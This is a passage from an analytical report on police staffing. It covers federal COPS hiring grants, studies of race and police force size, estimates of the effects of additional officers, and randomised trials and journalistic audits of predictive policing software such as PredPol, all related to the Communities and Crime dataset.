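| Minimum shift | 4 officers on patrol at all times (35,040 hours a year) ÷ 1,750 working hours per officer | 20 |
| Workload | 12,000 calls × 0.75 hours × 1.5 officers, with calls filling half of patrol time, ÷ 1,750 | 15 |

(The last two rows cover patrol only, so the town would also need supervisors and detectives.)

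Violent crime hardly affects any of these figures. A town this size typically records about 85 violent crimes a year, so doubling them would add less than 1 per cent to its 12,000 calls, although detectives spend much longer on a serious crime than a patrol officer spends on an ordinary call. Even if calls of every kind rose by 20 per cent, the workload figure would stay below the minimum shift. An inflated crime prediction would therefore change staffing in such a town mainly by leading the council to spend more.

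### Federal hiring grants

The closest real counterpart to dividing officers among towns by crime rate is the programme Congress created in 1994 to help local departments hire officers, run by the Justice Department's Office of Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS). According to the online appendix to *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, nearly every application succeeded before 2000, so crime can hardly have determined who received money. The grants later became competitive, and the office scored applications on fiscal need (30 to 75 per cent of the score), local crime (20 to 35 per cent) and plans for community policing (15 to 50 per cent). Half of the funding had to go to departments serving fewer than 150,000 people, and every state had to receive at least 0.5 per cent.

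Under those weights, a town with the maximum score for crime would gain only 10 to 17.5 points out of 100 over a town with half that score. A difference in fiscal need could easily offset that gain.

The 2026 notice offers up to $157.6 million for about 250 awards. A grant covers up to 75 per cent of an entry-level officer's salary and benefits for three years, normally up to $125,000 per officer. At that maximum, the money would fund about 1,260 officers nationwide. A department can request officers equal to at most 20 per cent of its current force, up to a limit of 50, so two towns with 50 officers each can request ten, even if one has twice as much crime.

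The notice offers additional consideration to applicants that choose certain focus areas, including violent crime, school policing and the clearing of homeless encampments. It also favours departments that cooperate with federal immigration authorities, hire veterans, serve rural areas or have critical staff shortages. An applicant earns the violent-crime preference by proposing to work on violent crime, and the notice gives no weight to local crime rates.

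In *FY 2026 COPS Hiring Program (CHP) Survey Questions*, the Justice Department still asks applicants for their 2024 and 2025 counts of homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny and vehicle theft, along with local poverty and unemployment rates. Applicants without the data must enter an estimate based on past years. They may not add shoppers or commuters to the population they serve, so crimes against visitors inflate the crime rate, as they do in Communities and Crime.

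Because applicants supply recent crime counts, the office does not need a model that predicts crime from census data. The main risk of unfairness comes from the records. If the counts affect awards, a department that classes more assaults as aggravated appears to have greater need. Another obstacle is that a town must normally pay at least 25 per cent of the cost in cash and keep each officer for a year after the federal money ends, though towns in severe fiscal distress can ask for a waiver of the cash payment.

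None of the research described so far documents a government using Communities and Crime, or a model trained on it, to set police numbers. The uses it describes are hypothetical or simulated, apart from Redmond's "funding match", which only helped departments argue for money. But a department could have used the free dataset to set police numbers without publishing the fact.

### Do cities with more black residents hire more police than their crime explains?

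Sociologists have long found that US cities with larger black populations employ more police per resident, even after accounting for recorded crime. The usual explanation is the minority-threat hypothesis, which Hubert Blalock set out in 1967. Under this hypothesis, members of a majority feel that their position is threatened as a minority grows, and they press the authorities for more control, including more police.

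Most early tests compared different cities at one point in time, so any unmeasured difference between the cities could explain the result. Kent and Jacobs (2005), in *Minority Threat And Police Strength From 1980 To 2000*, followed large cities through three censuses and compared each city with itself, which removes the influence of any city characteristic that stayed the same. They found that the link between black population share and police numbers had become considerably stronger by 2000.

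An alternative theory, "benign neglect", predicts the opposite for some cities. It holds that police pay less attention to crime among black residents who live apart from white residents. Researchers disagree about which theory fits segregated cities. Kent and Jacobs found that highly segregated cities with large black populations had smaller police forces. But in 2007, Stults and Baumer found larger forces in more segregated cities, according to the review in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021).

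Kent and Carmichael (2014), in *Racial Residential Segregation and Social Control*, tried to resolve the disagreement with data on 170 cities from 1980 to 2010. The most integrated cities had the fewest police, and police numbers rose with segregation before levelling off where segregation was very high. This curve could explain why studies that fitted straight lines disagreed, but it does not match the decline that Kent and Jacobs reported.

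Stults and Baumer also tested the psychological part of the theory in *Racial context and police force size*. White residents' fear of crime and sense of economic threat accounted for more than a third of the link between black population share and police numbers. Direct measures of prejudice against black people were unrelated to police numbers, according to a press summary, *Study examines correlation between race and police force size* (2007). Fear of crime is ambiguous evidence for the theory, since people may be afraid because of their neighbours' race or because of real danger that the records miss.

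Imperfect crime records also make the main result hard to interpret. Suppose that cities hire officers according to their true level of crime and nothing else, and that true crime has a correlation ρ with the black share of the population. Recorded crime contains random errors, so only a fraction r of its variation reflects true crime. If a researcher controls for recorded crime, the fraction of the original link between race and police numbers that remains is

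(1 − r) ÷ (1 − rρ²)

With r = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, this is 0.2 ÷ 0.608, or about a third. The researcher would find that cities with more black residents employ "too many" police for their crime, although race played no part in hiring. Comparing each city with itself over time removes lasting differences in how cities record crime, but random errors can then make up a larger share of the remaining variation.

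Another problem is that police reduce crime. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that each additional officer prevents about 18 to 24 serious crimes a year. A city that hired 100 officers because of high crime could then record roughly 2,000 fewer crimes a year, and its force would look too large for the crime that remained. Kent and Jacobs point out that residents may also demand police because of disorder that crime rates do not capture, and they included poverty and divorce rates to account for this.

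The studies give good evidence that police numbers rise with the black share of the population by more than recorded crime predicts, but weaker evidence that racial threat is the reason. They also concern large cities, while the typical community in Communities and Crime is more like a smaller city. Kent and Jacobs note that an earlier study found less support for the racial threat hypothesis in a sample with many smaller cities.

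If the excess is real, a rule that set police staffing strictly by crime would give cities with larger black populations fewer officers than they have now. Whether their residents would be better or worse off depends on what the officers who were cut had been doing.

### Measuring what one more officer does

A simple comparison of police numbers and crime cannot answer this, because cities hire officers in response to crime. Errors in the counts of officers also make their effect look smaller than it is. Chalfin and colleagues addressed these problems with data on cities that had more than 50,000 residents in 1980, covering 1981 to 2018. Their basic model is

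Yᵢₜ = β × Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γXᵢₜ + ρᵢ + ψₛₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is an outcome, such as homicides of black victims, in city i and year t. S is the number of officers in the previous year, and β is the effect of one more officer. X covers population, demographics, income, unemployment and city finances. The term ρ removes lasting differences between cities, ψ removes changes that affect a whole state in a given year, and ε is the remaining error.

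They estimated β with two instrumental variables. An instrument is a source of variation in police numbers that should be related to the outcome only through the police. For an instrument Z, and after removing the influence of the other variables, the estimate is

β = Cov(Z, Y) ÷ Cov(Z, S)

One instrument is a separate count of officers from the Census Bureau. If the FBI and Census counts contain unrelated errors, a change that appears in both is probably real. Swapping the roles of the two counts should then give the same answer, and it did in 15 of 16 tests. This method corrects errors in the counts but does not account for cities that hire because crime is rising. Chalfin and colleagues argue that budgets and hiring procedures prevent most cities from adding officers in response to crime within a year.

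The other instrument is the number of officers that a COPS grant allowed a city to hire. Chalfin and colleagues use it for 1990 to 2018 and assume that, among cities that applied, the size of the award did not depend on changes in local crime. This is questionable because the COPS office considered crime when scoring applications. If cities won grants after unusually violent years, crime might have fallen anyway. But the researchers found no trend in homicides before grants arrived and a lasting drop afterwards.

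Each officer covered by a grant was associated with about 3.2 additional officers on the force, more than the grant could have paid for. Cities that won grants may also have been hiring with their own money, and if the reason for that hiring also affected crime, the estimate would be biased. The Census count does not have this problem, so agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either alone.

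### Fewer homicides and more low-level arrests

The table shows the estimated yearly effect of one more officer.

| Outcome | Census count | COPS grants |
|---|---|---|
| All homicides | −0.058 | −0.103 |
| Homicides of black victims | −0.026 | −0.050 |
| Homicides of white victims | −0.016 | −0.044 |
| Low-level arrests | +7.1 | +22.0 |
| Low-level arrests of black people | +2.2 | +8.2 |
| Low-level arrests of white people | +5.0 | +14.0 |
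| Arrests for serious offences | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Serious crimes | −17.8 | −23.5 |

(Serious offences are the seven on the grant application. Low-level offences include drug possession, liquor violations, loitering and disorderly conduct. Arrest figures for white people include most Hispanic people, but homicide figures do not.)

A city prevents one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers it hires, at a cost of $1.6 million to $2.7 million. The estimates based on the Census count and on grants differ partly because they cover different years. When limited to the years from 1990, the Census-based estimate is about 0.09 homicides prevented per officer per year, close to the grant-based estimate.

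Chalfin and colleagues describe the reduction in homicides per head as twice as large for black residents. The estimate is about three times as large using the Census count and 1.5 times as large using the grants, and both differences are statistically significant. Arrests per head for serious offences also fell four to six times as much for black residents. Serious crimes fell too, so the officers seem to have reduced crime mainly by deterring it rather than by locking up more offenders.

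Low-level arrests rose for both black and white people. About 60 per cent of the additional arrests were of white people, but the increase per head was larger for black people, by 20 per cent in the estimate using the Census count and 70 per cent in the estimate using the grants. Neither difference is statistically significant. The gap is clearer for liquor violations and drug possession, where the increase was 2.5 to 3 times as large for black residents.

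That last comparison may partly reflect record-keeping. With the Census count, each additional officer led to about 12 more arrests for liquor and drug possession but nearly seven fewer "uncategorised" arrests, and the racial difference in uncategorised arrests was in the opposite direction. Some officers may have made the same arrests as before but recorded them under a more specific heading. The total for all low-level arrests avoids this problem because it includes the uncategorised ones.

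A staffing rule based on the violent crime rate, the target in Communities and Crime, would not reliably send officers where they prevent the most violence, even if the predictions were perfect. Each additional officer prevented about four to five violent crimes a year, around 80 per cent of them robberies. In the dataset, however, robberies make up only 28 per cent of the average violent crime rate and assaults make up 64 per cent. A town with a high predicted rate because of its assaults may therefore benefit less from more officers than a town with a lower rate and more robberies.

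Like earlier researchers, Chalfin and colleagues find that more police reduce crime. They describe a strong consensus on this, citing evidence that includes three studies of COPS-funded hiring, by Evans and Owens (2007), Mello (2019) and Weisburst (2019). Those studies typically included smaller cities, which makes them closer to Communities and Crime. Chalfin and colleagues' breakdown of benefits and arrests by race was new.

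### Cities with large black populations

The average results may not hold in the cities where concern about race and policing would be greatest. In the 2020 working-paper version of *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin and colleagues grouped the cities by the black share of their population in 1980 and estimated the effects for each group. The main text of the published article omits this comparison.

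| Effect of one more officer | Method | Cities 3–27% black | Cities over 27% black |
|---|---|---|---|
| All homicides | Census count | −0.066 | +0.012* |
| | COPS grants | −0.102 | −0.098 |
| Homicides of black victims | Census count | −0.030 | +0.021* |
| | COPS grants | −0.049 | −0.024* |
| Low-level arrests of black people | Census count | +1.3 | +6.8 |
| | COPS grants | +7.1 | +19.2* |
| Arrests for serious offences | Census count | −1.6 | +0.8* |
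| | COPS grants | −2.0 | +8.0 |

(An asterisk marks an estimate that is not distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 per cent level.)

In the cities with the largest black populations, black residents seem to have received less protection from each new officer and more low-level arrests. Chalfin and colleagues conclude that adding officers may not reduce homicides of black residents in these cities, and that the results support the view that black communities are both over-policed and under-policed.

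The evidence that additional officers lead to more arrests is stronger than the evidence that they provide no protection. The grant-based estimate for black victims is compatible with anything from 0.071 fewer homicides per officer to 0.023 more, which includes the effect in the middle group. The estimate based on the Census count makes a benefit that large unlikely. One method also shows a clear reduction in total homicides in these cities, while the other shows none.

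Half of the communities in Communities and Crime have a black population below 3 per cent. In large cities below that level, the estimate based on the Census count shows no clear effect of police numbers on total homicides, and the grants changed police numbers too little to give a useful estimate. The study therefore provides little evidence about these communities, most of which are also much smaller than the cities it covers.

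### Protection and burden for the same residents

These estimates can indicate the possible effects of imposing parity on crime predictions. In the earlier example of two towns with 50,000 residents each, parity moves about 17 of their 100 shared officers from Alder to Birch. Alder has more black residents and twice as much violent crime as Birch.

If murders are 1 per cent of violent crime, as in Communities and Crime, Alder has about four a year and Birch two. The main estimates imply that Alder would have 1 to 1.7 more homicides a year and Birch 1 to 1.7 fewer. That reduction would eliminate most of Birch's homicides, so the effect per officer found in big cities probably does not apply to small towns.

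In another version of the model, which measures percentage changes, a 1 per cent larger force is associated with about 0.5 per cent fewer homicides. This version implies that parity would lead to about 0.6 more homicides in Alder and 0.4 fewer in Birch, which is more plausible. Both versions imply more homicides in Alder under parity.

Parity would also mean about 120 to 370 fewer low-level arrests a year in Alder, and that many more in Birch, assuming 7 to 22 such arrests per officer. A low-level arrest can lead to someone losing a job or to a violent encounter with police. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that hiring enough officers to prevent one homicide would also lead to seven to ten incidents in which police use force, four or five of them involving a black civilian.

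With accurate predictions, Alder would keep both the protection and the arrests. Whether its residents should prefer that depends on how they weigh a small reduction in the risk of death against a much more common risk of arrest. The two risks also fall on different people, since the person whose life an officer saves is rarely the one arrested for drinking in public. No fairness rule for predictions includes either risk. Heidari and colleagues had to assume that a lower crime prediction always benefits a mostly nonwhite town, and these results support neither that assumption nor its opposite.

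Changing what officers do may be a better way to reduce the burden than changing the prediction. Chalfin and colleagues suggest decriminalising possession of small amounts of drugs, because drug arrests account for much of the racial difference and officers have wide discretion over them. They also say officers tend to follow managers' instructions closely. Alder could then keep its officers and make fewer low-level arrests. In *When cities add cops, Black residents could have the most to gain* (Chalfin, Weisburst and Williams, 2021), three of the researchers argue that most Americans, black and white, want police to be improved rather than abolished.

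### What the estimates leave out

The instruments isolate changes in the number of officers a city employs, but the data do not show where those officers worked or what they did. A chief could assign ten new officers to foot patrol around a few violent street corners, to traffic stops or to answering calls faster. The estimates average over the choices hundreds of chiefs made between 1981 and 2018, so they cannot show which choice prevented homicides, or whether a city could have prevented as many with fewer arrests.

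Low-level arrests rose most in the cities where the benefits seemed smallest. The working paper concludes from this that the presence of officers, not the number of arrests they make, reduces crime. But cities with large black populations differ from others in many ways, including how they train and manage their police, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of arrests.

The estimates also don't show how police compare with every other use of the money. Chalfin and colleagues held each city's total spending constant, so they measured an officer's effect relative to whatever the city would otherwise have bought. Cities have rarely moved large sums from police to alternatives such as street lighting, summer jobs or the repair of vacant lots, which have reduced crime in some trials. A town with a high predicted crime rate might gain more from one of these than from another officer, but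 its predicted rate would be the same either way.

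## What field tests and audits of crime forecasting show

Cities have to decide where police officers patrol as well as how many to hire. Since about 2011, companies have sold police departments software that forecasts where crime is most likely during the next shift, so that officers can go there between calls. Researchers have tested these forecasts in randomised trials, and journalists and official inspectors have examined what happened when departments used them.

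### Forecasts for a city block

A model trained on Communities and Crime makes one prediction for a whole town, using census figures that change slowly. PredPol, the most studied forecasting product, divides a city into boxes about 150 metres (500 feet) wide and updates its forecast every day from recent crimes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give this formula for the expected rate of crime in box n at time t:

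λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The term μₙ is the box's steady rate, estimated from the past 365 days. The sum covers earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each one adds risk that fades over time, faster when ω is larger. The term θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. Suppose a box has a steady rate of one crime every 100 days, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately raises the daily risk from 1 to 3 per cent, and ten days later it is down to about 1.7 per cent.

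In the trials, the software put the 20 boxes with the highest rates in each police division on a map for officers. (Other systems score people instead of places. The Los Angeles Police Department, or LAPD, kept a separate list of "chronic offenders", for example.)

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues first compared the software's accuracy with that of the crime analysts who normally chose where to send patrols. The software and an analyst each picked 20 boxes per 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol.

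| Share of crimes in the chosen boxes | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent (England) | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, but none of the analysts did significantly better than a map of the past week's crimes. In Southwest, that map predicted 2.9 per cent of crimes, more than the analyst did.

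The boxes selected by the software also changed little. In Southwest, 97 per cent of them appeared again the next day and 62 per cent a month later. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. Much of the software's advantage may come from repeatedly selecting places with lasting crime problems. A simple count of each box's crimes over the past year might find most of the same places, but Mohler and colleagues do not report that comparison.

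The Kent trial tested only accuracy. In three Los Angeles divisions, the researchers also tested whether the forecasts reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered a combined 510 days in the three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013.

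The best-known result is that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. It comes from a regression:

crimes per day = usual rate in the division + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

On days with the software's map, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol (β ≈ −0.001). At the average amount of patrol, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. With the analyst's map, the reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant.

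This estimate is weaker than it looks because the map officers received was chosen at random, but the time they spent in the boxes was not. Officers patrolled the boxes when they were not answering calls. On days with more crime, they would have had more calls and less time for the boxes, so high crime would go with low patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Comparing days according to the map that officers received avoids this problem. The counts that Mohler and colleagues published with their accuracy results make the comparison possible:

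| Division | Software's map | Analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 crimes in 62 days | 347 in 62 days |
| North Hollywood | 611 in 70 days | 732 in 82 days |
| Southwest | 981 in 117 days | 986 in 117 days |

After adjusting for the number of days, crime was about 1 per cent lower with the software's map. Chance could easily produce a difference of 3 per cent in either direction, so the software may have been somewhat better than the analysts or no better.

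The 7.4 per cent is also hard to reconcile with how little crime the boxes contained. In Southwest, the software's boxes had 46 crimes on the days when officers used the analyst's map and 38 when they used the software's, a difference of eight in a division with nearly 1,000 crimes over the same number of days. Preventing all 46 would have reduced the division's crime by only 4.7 per cent. For the larger figure to hold there, patrols must have prevented much crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues suggest this could happen because an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours.

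The researchers wanted to compare the software with the analysts' existing practice, so officers had one map or the other on every day of the trial. The trial therefore cannot show whether either map worked better than no map.

Two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board. The two founders and a third author later conceded that the data were too imprecise to conclude that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did. Yet CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that summarises evidence, describes the 7.4 per cent as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

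Other trials have not settled the matter. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an overview by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. In Atlanta, crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in two zones that piloted PredPol in 2013 and rose elsewhere, but this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. A randomised experiment in Philadelphia found less property crime where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but the result is uncertain because the areas were so small and crimes in them so rare.

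### Arrests under the two maps

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the software changed who was arrested. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the software's forecasts and days when they used an analyst's. On the software days, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third.

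Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on software days. The software's boxes also had more crime, so the researchers compared arrests per crime:

| Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes | Software's map | Analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 8.5 | 14.9 |
| North Hollywood | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Southwest | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Only the Foothill difference is statistically significant. The doubling therefore seems to reflect where the boxes were rather than harsher policing within them, though the distinction makes little difference to residents.

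The study only compared arrests under the software's maps with arrests under the analysts' maps. Both maps sent officers to boxes, so if the analysts' choices already led to unequal arrests, the study would not detect software that did the same. The boxes covered at most 1.3 per cent of a division's area, and most arrests probably happened elsewhere, so the division-wide comparison could miss differences inside the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops or searches and could not tell whether the arrests were biased. They also warn that their result may not hold for forecasts of offences where police have more discretion.

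### Boxes with and without patrols

A later study, Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), comes closer to the missing comparison. It covers a large urban area that used PredPol and that Jabri promised not to name. In November 2019 the department added home and business burglaries to the crimes it wanted forecast, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones that they did not.

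Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30 per cent lower in the boxes that officers received, or about three fewer crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift. It also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so offenders do not seem to have just moved next door. If forecasts catch 5 to 10 per cent of a district's crime, as they did in the trials, a 30 per cent reduction inside the boxes would lower the district's total by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. The department had no records of where its cars went, so nobody knows how much patrolling it took to produce the effect.

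The results by race are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for robbery and aggravated assault fell, with no matching fall for black people. Jabri considers this consistent with unequal enforcement. But arrests of black people for these crimes did not clearly rise, so patrols may also have deterred the two groups differently. There was weaker evidence that traffic arrests of black people rose, and officers have the most discretion in traffic stops.

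Most simulations of feedback loops assume that patrols add records and prevent no crime. In Jabri's study, patrols reduced recorded serious crime, which would lower the next forecast. But they also increased reports of gunfire, which the forecast uses too, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. The estimated increase is larger than the average number of such reports, so its exact size is doubtful. Whether a feedback loop raises or lowers forecasts seems to depend on which incidents a department enters into the software.

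### Who lives where the forecasts fall

In the largest audit, the technology news outlets The Markup (2021) and Gizmodo analysed PredPol reports that Gizmodo had found on an unprotected server. They kept 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties from 2018 to 2021 and matched them to census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. For each jurisdiction, they calculated how closely the number of predictions in a block group followed the make-up of its residents.

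| Group | Median correlation with number of predictions |
|---|---|
| White residents | −0.26 |
| Asian residents | −0.07 |
| Latino residents | 0.14 |
| Black residents | 0.16 |
| Households with income under $45,000 | 0.27 |
| Households with income over $200,000 | −0.21 |

These correlations are modest, but the differences are clearer in the block groups with the most predictions. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the 5 per cent of block groups with the most predictions had a higher share of black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In only eight did they have a higher share of white residents. In Salisbury, Maryland, the black share was 26 per cent in the typical block group and 51 per cent in the most targeted ones.

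Some places did not fit the pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on the car parks of shopping centres and sports fields in richer, whiter areas, and the analysis counted them as predictions for the people living nearby.

PredPol's chief executive replied that the software has no demographic data and that an area gets more predictions because its residents report more crime. The audit cannot test that explanation because it compared predictions with residents' demographics and not with reported crime. It measured departures from statistical parity, which even a perfectly accurate forecast would show if crime were higher in poorer neighbourhoods. The Markup also found more arrests per resident in the most targeted areas, but arrests depend partly on where police already patrol.

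The audit's findings about which crimes departments chose to forecast are more damaging. Drug forecasts are the most likely to repeat past patrol patterns, and PredPol had defended its product by saying that it did not use drug offences. But The Markup found nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. The company said it advises departments against forecasting drug crimes but leaves the decision to them.

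PredPol also had a chance to reduce the disparity. According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of the company's founders found that if the software had been used in Indianapolis, Latino residents would have experienced two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". Parity creates the same conflict between towns, and the company's argument depends on the patrols protecting people in practice.

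### How often the forecasts came true

Two years later, the reporters checked whether the forecasts were right. They could do this only for Plainfield, New Jersey, because no other city gave them enough data on officers' visits to exclude predictions where a patrol might have prevented the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018. Only 0.6 per cent of the predictions for robbery or aggravated assault and 0.1 per cent of those for burglary matched a reported crime.

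These figures sound incompatible with the trials, in which the software easily beat the analysts. The main difference is in what the researchers counted. Mohler and colleagues reported the share of crimes that fell in a box, while The Markup emphasised the share of boxes that had a crime. The table gives both for each place. (For the trials, the last column divides the number of correctly predicted crimes by the number of boxes, so it is approximate.)

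| Place and crimes | Crimes that the forecast caught | Predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, burglary, vehicle crime and criminal damage | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Southwest Los Angeles, burglary and vehicle crime | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Plainfield, robbery and aggravated assault | 14% | 0.6% |
| Plainfield, burglary | 7% | 0.1% |

Nearly all predictions failed in the trials too. A forecast of serious crime on one block during one half-day will usually be wrong, because such crime is rare at that scale.

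A better test is to compare the predictions with chance. Plainfield's predictions covered about 360 locations. If the city's 139 robberies and aggravated assaults had been spread evenly across those locations and the 297 days, about 0.07 per cent of predictions would have come true by chance. The software's success rate for these crimes was eight or nine times that, but for burglary it was only about twice the rate expected by chance. The Markup's conclusion that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" therefore fits the burglary forecasts better than the others. Both results rest on few matches, with 20 for robbery and assault and eight for burglary.

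Beating chance is still a low standard, since police already know where much of the crime is. The Markup cites a Seattle study that found 4.5 per cent of blocks had half of all reported crime over 14 years. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

### What officers did with the forecasts

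The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that more than one in 33 US residents were potentially subject to PredPol-directed patrols. Not all of them were necessarily patrolled, because many officers ignored the forecasts. In Plainfield, officers visited the predicted place at the predicted time for 129 of 23,760 predictions, and city officials said those visits were coincidences. In the 11 departments that shared arrest records, arrests in predicted areas were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on days without one. This does not contradict the doubling of arrests in the Los Angeles boxes, because that study compared arrests in different places, while The Markup compared arrests in the same places on different days.

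The most detailed official account of routine use is the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, from March 2019. By then the LAPD was using PredPol only for vehicle crime. The inspectors wanted to know whether more patrol time in PredPol's prediction boxes went with less crime, but they gave up on the comparison because the department's two systems for recording patrol time disagreed too much. In the Devonshire area, one system had 3,877 hours for the year and the other had 901. In Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373.

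In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and about 74 per cent lasted less than a minute. Most were probably officers driving through. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The average visit lasted about three minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the trial, but the trial relied on officers to log their own stops, which would leave out most drive-throughs. Routine use may have involved much less patrol than the trial, and so less of any benefit or burden from it. The inspectors thought that the short visits probably limited the effect on residents, although some boxes received many visits.

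Courthouse News reported that after the review, the LAPD said it would end its list of likely offenders and rework its place-based strategies. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using the software. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool", and a spokesman in West Springfield, Massachusetts, saw no need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew". Only Elgin's police expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities. Police in Decatur, Georgia, still used the forecasts to guide patrols and liked them.

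PredPol, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023 and did not respond to the Plainfield findings. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model, so the Plainfield results are not evidence about the replacement. Place-based forecasting continued in the United States after its best-known supplier closed, but the published tests are mostly of Geolitica's discontinued product.

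### British forces and European law

Amnesty International's February 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that 32 UK police forces had used tools that forecast crime by place and 11 had used tools that assess people, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. Amnesty argues that the tools send police back to communities they have over-policed, and that the resulting stops and searches enter the data for the next forecast. Amnesty wants both kinds of tool banned. Amnesty International UK's *19,000 people called UK ban crime predicting tech* describes the campaign that followed.

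The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, replied that the public would expect them to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. It called hotspot policing and visible patrols "the bedrock of community policing", but accepted that stop and search can harm people, particularly black people.

Amnesty and the police are partly arguing about different kinds of data. Amnesty's objection is strongest when a forecast uses stop-and-search or intelligence records, which depend on what officers choose to do, while the police defence is strongest for crimes that victims report. The number of forces using forecasting tools does not show which data each tool uses or whether it changed patrols, arrests or crime.

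A House of Lords committee warned in 2022 of a "vicious circle" in which patrols detect more crime in the places that forecasts pick out. The government largely rejected the committee's recommendations that July, saying that existing checks were comprehensive and that police should decide how best to use new technology within the powers Parliament gives them.

The European Union's AI Act bans crime prediction only where a system profiles individuals or assesses their risk of offending. Computer Weekly reports that the ban does not cover place-based tools, although Fair Trials, a campaign group, had argued that forecasts about areas can have the same effect. The ban would therefore not cover a model that predicts crime rates for whole towns.

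### From blocks to towns

Little of the evidence on whether forecasts reduce crime applies to staffing whole communities. The trials moved officers who were already on duty from one block to another, often for minutes at a time. They did not test what happens when one town gains officers and another loses them. Block-level forecasts are useful because crime is so concentrated within a city, and a single rate for a whole town does not show where it is concentrated.

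The audits' measurement problems are also relevant to Communities and Crime. The Markup could not tell accurate forecasts from biased ones because it had no crime counts to compare with the predictions. Communities and Crime includes crime counts, so researchers can check whether towns with the same recorded crime get different predictions. The objection from West Springfield also applies, because a government that awards police grants can already ask for each town's recent crime figures.

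Many officers drove through a box on the map in 30 seconds or ignored the map altogether. If a state tied grants to a formula, a town probably could not ignore its prediction in the same way, and an error could affect its police budget for years.
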